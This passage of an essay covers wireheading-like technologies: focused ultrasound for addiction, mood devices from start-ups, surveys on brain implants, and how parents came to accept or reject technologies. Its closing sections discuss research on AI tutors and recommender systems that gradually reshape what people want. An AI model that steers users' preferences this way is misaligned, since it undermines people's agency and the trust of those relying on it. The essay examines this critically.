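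Focused ultrasound could do something similar without an operation. It sends sound waves through the skull that converge on a chosen spot deep in the brain. *Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation* describes eight people with severe opioid addiction who each had one 20-minute session aimed at the nucleus accumbens. Their median craving when they saw reminders of drugs fell from 6.9 out of 10 to 0.6 after 90 days, and five of them stayed abstinent throughout. There was no comparison group, so some of the drop may have come from patients expecting the treatment to work.

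Focused ultrasound can also cause harm. Meakem's *Elevating the Discussion* reports that a participant in an ultrasound trial for addiction at West Virginia University suffered small bleeds and swelling in the brain, lost consciousness and had trouble remembering things. The researchers initially left some of the machine's settings out of their report because the manufacturer had prohibited their publication, but later released them. The cavitation standards meant to prevent this kind of injury cover diagnostic scans but not therapeutic ultrasound. According to the Focused Ultrasound Foundation, no regulator has yet approved the technique for addiction.

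Gentler methods are at an earlier stage. Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Non-Invasive Low-Power Electrical Stimulation Is Shown in Trial to Modulate Brain Circuitry* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a single session of weak current through the scalp reduced the brain's response to drug cues. Many more people already take GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide for diabetes or weight loss. These drugs reduce appetite, and small early trials suggest they may also reduce craving for alcohol.

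A treatment that reliably removed craving would help people stick to their decision to refuse. The woman with the pain implant begged her family to limit her access to it. If a weekly injection could have stopped her craving the stimulation, she wouldn't have needed their help. Such a treatment would also help people who use social media more than they plan to, but not students who stay on TikTok because their friends are there.

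But the treatment could also make people more willing to try the wire. Many people avoid dangerous pleasures because they're afraid of getting hooked, and a dependable cure would remove that fear. The net effect depends on why people refuse now. Those who refuse only because of addiction might change their minds, but a cure would give no new reason to accept to people who think a life on the wire is empty.

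A treatment that reduced every desire would be a bad one, since it might leave people indifferent to food and company. The signal that guided the new settings for the young man whose cravings came back seemed specific to drugs, so his doctors thought they weren't simply blunting reward in general. But he was only one patient, and he had several other disorders. Still, his electrode was in the same region as that of the German man who asked to be a little happier, so surgeons may be able to use similar equipment to reduce one desire or to raise someone's mood.

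### Companies that want to improve everyone's mood

Some companies plan to start with patients and then sell to everyone else. Nudge, an American start-up co-founded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Fred Ehrsam, is developing focused ultrasound for the brain. In *Our Mission, Technology, and Approach*, Nudge says it will first try to treat conditions such as addiction, chronic pain and anxiety, and that it expects "everyone" to use the technology later for mood, focus and memory. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Billionaire Hires Neuralink Employees for Brain Startup* (2025) reports that Ehrsam hopes for a headset that improves mood at the push of a button, and that scientists still have many questions about the plan. Ehrsam has also spoken of a headphone-like version for healthy people, according to The Debrief.

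This is close to the route that Turchin and Denkenberger feared, in which people get a device for a respectable purpose and gradually put it to other uses. But the current product is still far from what is planned. Nudge's *About Our Studies* says that the company's current studies test whether the device is feasible, not whether it works as a treatment. The founder of Grey Matter Neurosciences in Toronto says in Curing with Sound's *Focused Ultrasound for Depression and Beyond with Grey Matter Neurosciences* that the company expects to begin a pilot trial of its ultrasound helmet for depression in early 2027 and later aims to offer treatment at home.

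Weaker devices are closer to being sold to the public. *Scientists develop device to reduce stress* (Kim, 2026) describes SONA, which fits on the ear and stimulates the vagus nerve, which helps to calm the body. Its sensors measure breathing and the small variations in time between heartbeats, and the device uses these measurements to adjust the stimulation until the body responds. Doctors told Kim that the mechanism was plausible, but it is much less certain that users would feel better in ordinary life. The chief executive of NextSense, which sells earbuds to improve sleep, imagines people changing their moods as readily as they change their minds. He told Athletech News that the technology might eventually help people to quit smoking or have difficult conversations.

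SONA is meant to relax people, which isn't much like wireheading. Its design is more interesting than the strength of its effect, because it measures the user and keeps adjusting until she relaxes. Heart rate doesn't show whether someone is tense for no reason or because her landlord is about to evict her. If SONA calms her when she is facing eviction, she may be slower to look for another flat.

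### What people say about implants

Surveys about brain devices mostly cover ability or illness, so they give only indirect evidence about pleasure. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 78% of American adults said they wouldn't want an implant that helped them process information faster and more accurately, and 20% said they would. When YouGov asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider a brain chip, 20% said they would.

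Americans' resistance hadn't faded over the previous few years. In 2016, two-thirds had said they wouldn't want a chip to improve their concentration, though the question was worded slightly differently. But in the later poll, 59% said widespread use would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said the same if the implant didn't need surgery.

A British survey gives more detail about surgery. In *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025) asked 806 adults which kinds of brain-computer interface they would consider for various purposes, allowing more than one answer. The table shows the counts as shares of respondents.

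| Purpose | Implant | Device without surgery | No device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete paralysis | 78% | 51% | 8% |
| Parkinson's disease | 65% | 59% | 7% |
| Depression | 11% | 60% | 36% |
| Anxiety | 9% | 58% | 39% |
| Better memory or attention | 13% | 48% | 45% |

For depression, more than five times as many people would consider a device that doesn't require surgery as would consider an implant. When El-Osta and colleagues asked what would put people off an implant, 595 chose the risks of the operation and 541 the cost, while only 203 chose possible changes to their mood. Engineers could remove most of these obstacles. The sample wasn't representative, though (two-thirds were atheists), and 65% had never heard of such devices, so many were probably giving a first impression.

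Surgery can't fully explain the resistance. For *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (2026), Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues at Volkswagen and Chemnitz University of Technology gave 1,142 Germans short descriptions of a wearable brain device. Participants were more willing to use it to restore a lost ability than to preserve or improve a normal one. They also thought restoration was fairer and more acceptable, and these moral judgements statistically accounted for the difference in willingness. However, participants rated the device's morality and their willingness to use it in the same sitting, so some may have called a device unethical because they disliked it.

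Many Americans also object on moral grounds. In the 2022 poll, 63% said that brain chips for faster thinking meddle with nature and cross a line, including 81% of the most religious and half of the least religious. Better hardware won't change that opinion, and it could become more common if Miller is right about who will have the children.

Asking about something milder can easily produce a more encouraging figure. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) reports a poll of 500 American consumers by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that expects brain devices to become a consumer market. The 39% were interested in brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood. Their interest in sensing doesn't show that they would accept a device that changes their mood.

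### What parents came to accept

Parents have often accepted technologies that seemed unnatural at first. When the first baby conceived by IVF was born in 1978, critics warned that doctors were manufacturing people. Millions of children have since been born through IVF, and most parents now regard it as an ordinary treatment for infertility. Many Deaf people strongly opposed cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, objecting that the surgery treated a community with its own language as a medical problem. But most deaf children have hearing parents, and many of those parents chose the implant.

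The Snoo, a robotic bassinet, is a smaller case but closer to engineered reward. When it hears crying, it plays white noise and shakes the baby with increasing vigour until the baby goes back to sleep. In Disegno's *The Robotics of Modern Parenting*, the writer was uncomfortable with the idea of delegating this to a machine, and a child psychologist said that it must have some long-term effect on the relationship between parent and child. But two of the writer's friends had bought one and were delighted with it, though one insisted that "no parent wants to call it a robot". Its designer had intentionally made it look like furniture.

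Parents have changed their minds in the other direction as well. In the nineteenth century, many gave crying babies soothing syrups that contained morphine. The syrups quieted the babies but killed some of them. Doctors campaigned against the syrups, and an American law of 1906 forced manufacturers to name the drug on the label. Since then hardly any parent has wanted to give a healthy child opiates, and this resistance has lasted even though the drugs adults take have changed enormously. Tobacco also lost its respectability, though more slowly.

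Stimulant medication shows that a drug's chemistry doesn't determine whether parents accept it. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), acts on dopamine in much the same way as cocaine, and some other ADHD drugs are amphetamines. Parents who would be horrified to find their son with cocaine give him one of these drugs because a small dose by mouth acts slowly and helps him finish his homework.

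The accepted technologies seem to differ from the rejected ones mainly in what the child can do afterwards. A cochlear implant lets a child hear speech, and a stimulant may let him concentrate. IVF gives him life and requires nothing more of him. The morphine only made the baby quiet. Limits matter too. A smoking habit has no set end, whereas the Snoo turns itself off after three minutes if the baby is still crying, because the baby may need food or a person, and parents stop using it after about six months.

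Harm is the other obvious difference, but its effect on parents' decisions is hard to separate from that of ability because the rejected products all turned out to be dangerous. No society has yet had to decide whether to allow children an intense pleasure that is both harmless and useless. The closest case may be sweets, which parents allow in small amounts. If parents care most about ability, they would readily accept the tutor and keep refusing the wire even when it was safe. If they care mainly about harm, they might come to treat a safe wire like sweets and allow it in short sessions.

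### Would competition force parents to follow?

In the 2022 poll, 60% of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread. Parents might feel this pressure most. Suppose thirty children compete for ten places at a selective school, and the boy with the four offers would come tenth without help. If the five children just below him get AI tutors that lift them above him, he drops to fifteenth and loses his place. If all thirty get tutors, he is tenth again, and the places go to the same children as they would have without tutors.

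His mother might therefore buy the tutor even if she disliked it, much as students stay on an app they wish didn't exist. The example slightly understates the tutor's benefits, because all thirty children would also read better. The same pressure would do more harm if it led parents to buy an attention implant with side effects.

But this pressure applies only to products that help a child get ahead. A classmate on the pleasure wire isn't competing, which leaves more places for other children. As long as schools and employers reward ability, competition should push parents towards enhancement and away from pure pleasure. The modest mood implant is harder to classify, since a cheerful child may do better in interviews and make friends more easily.

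Employers can also add pressure. The magazine Disegno found that more than 30 American companies lent employees a Snoo. Harvey Karp, the paediatrician who co-created it, told the magazine that these companies benefit immediately, such as through fewer errors and less absence. A mother who prefers to get up in the night herself may then seem more tired at work than colleagues who use one. Governments can resist such pressure, and some American states have already banned employers from requiring microchips or other implants.

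People can resist pressure to follow others. Parents who want an advantage for their children have known about stimulants for decades, but most haven't sought them for a child without ADHD. If machines eventually did all the work, as in Bostrom's utopia, there would be no jobs to compete for and much less reason to follow the neighbours. The boy's friends might be a greater problem, because if they all spent their afternoons in the immersive world and his mother kept him out of it, he would have nobody to play with.

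### When the help changes the person who judges it

Karp asked graduate students who were about to test a prototype of the Snoo what they would pay for one, and they suggested $200 or $300. Two weeks later, he says, they were willing to pay $5,000 to keep it. We can't tell from the price whether they had simply discovered how well it worked or had become so dependent on it that they couldn't bear the thought of going back.

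The same doubt applies to any help that affects what people want. Lehman's *Machine Love* (2023) criticises the assumption, built into most recommendation systems, that people's choices reveal what they truly want. He argues that this assumption stops making sense once engineers can create desires, because people's choices then partly reflect the engineering. He illustrates this with a simulated character that moves around a grid to meet needs such as shelter and belonging. In one version, the most attractive squares also meet its needs best. In another, Lehman adds squares that look like a very good source of belonging but satisfy that need slowly, as a social media feed might. The character is bound to spend a lot of time on these squares, and a company that measured only visits would think the character was thriving.

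Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that even an honest AI that does what people intend can gradually change their intentions and narrow their options. In their simulations, AI systems drastically changed people's goals even when other influences were ten to a hundred times stronger. These are simple models, not observations of people, but a small, steady bias can add up. Suppose a boy's tutor likes to recommend science, and each lesson multiplies the odds that the boy will prefer it to history by 1.002. If he starts with no preference, after a thousand lessons there is about an 88% chance that he'll prefer science. Neither he nor his mother would notice the effect of any one lesson.

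Teachers and parents also change what children want, usually on purpose. If a teacher gets a boy who hated reading at eight to love it by twelve, hardly anyone thinks his love of books is suspect. So showing that an AI changed someone's preferences isn't enough to make the new ones suspect. It matters more whether whoever runs the system profits from the change, and whether the person can still find out about the alternatives and choose one.

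Researchers could check whether people approve of a device only because they depend on it by asking what they want before they use it and again after a few months without it. The Snoo bassinet provides a small example. Disegno went back to a couple who owned one around their son's first birthday, when he should have been out of it for months, and they still thought all bassinets would be like it in future. They no longer needed it to get through the night, so dependence is a poor explanation for their approval. Mitelut and colleagues also propose building limits into the AI itself, so that a system couldn't shift people's values beyond a certain point even if they seemed to welcome it.

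These checks work less well for children. A girl who has had an AI companion since she was three has no earlier opinion to compare with her current one, and a few months without it might feel like losing a sister. Her mother remembers life before the companion and can compare. But if the mother has asked an AI about every tantrum and bedtime since the girl was born, its advice may have changed her own idea of a good childhood.
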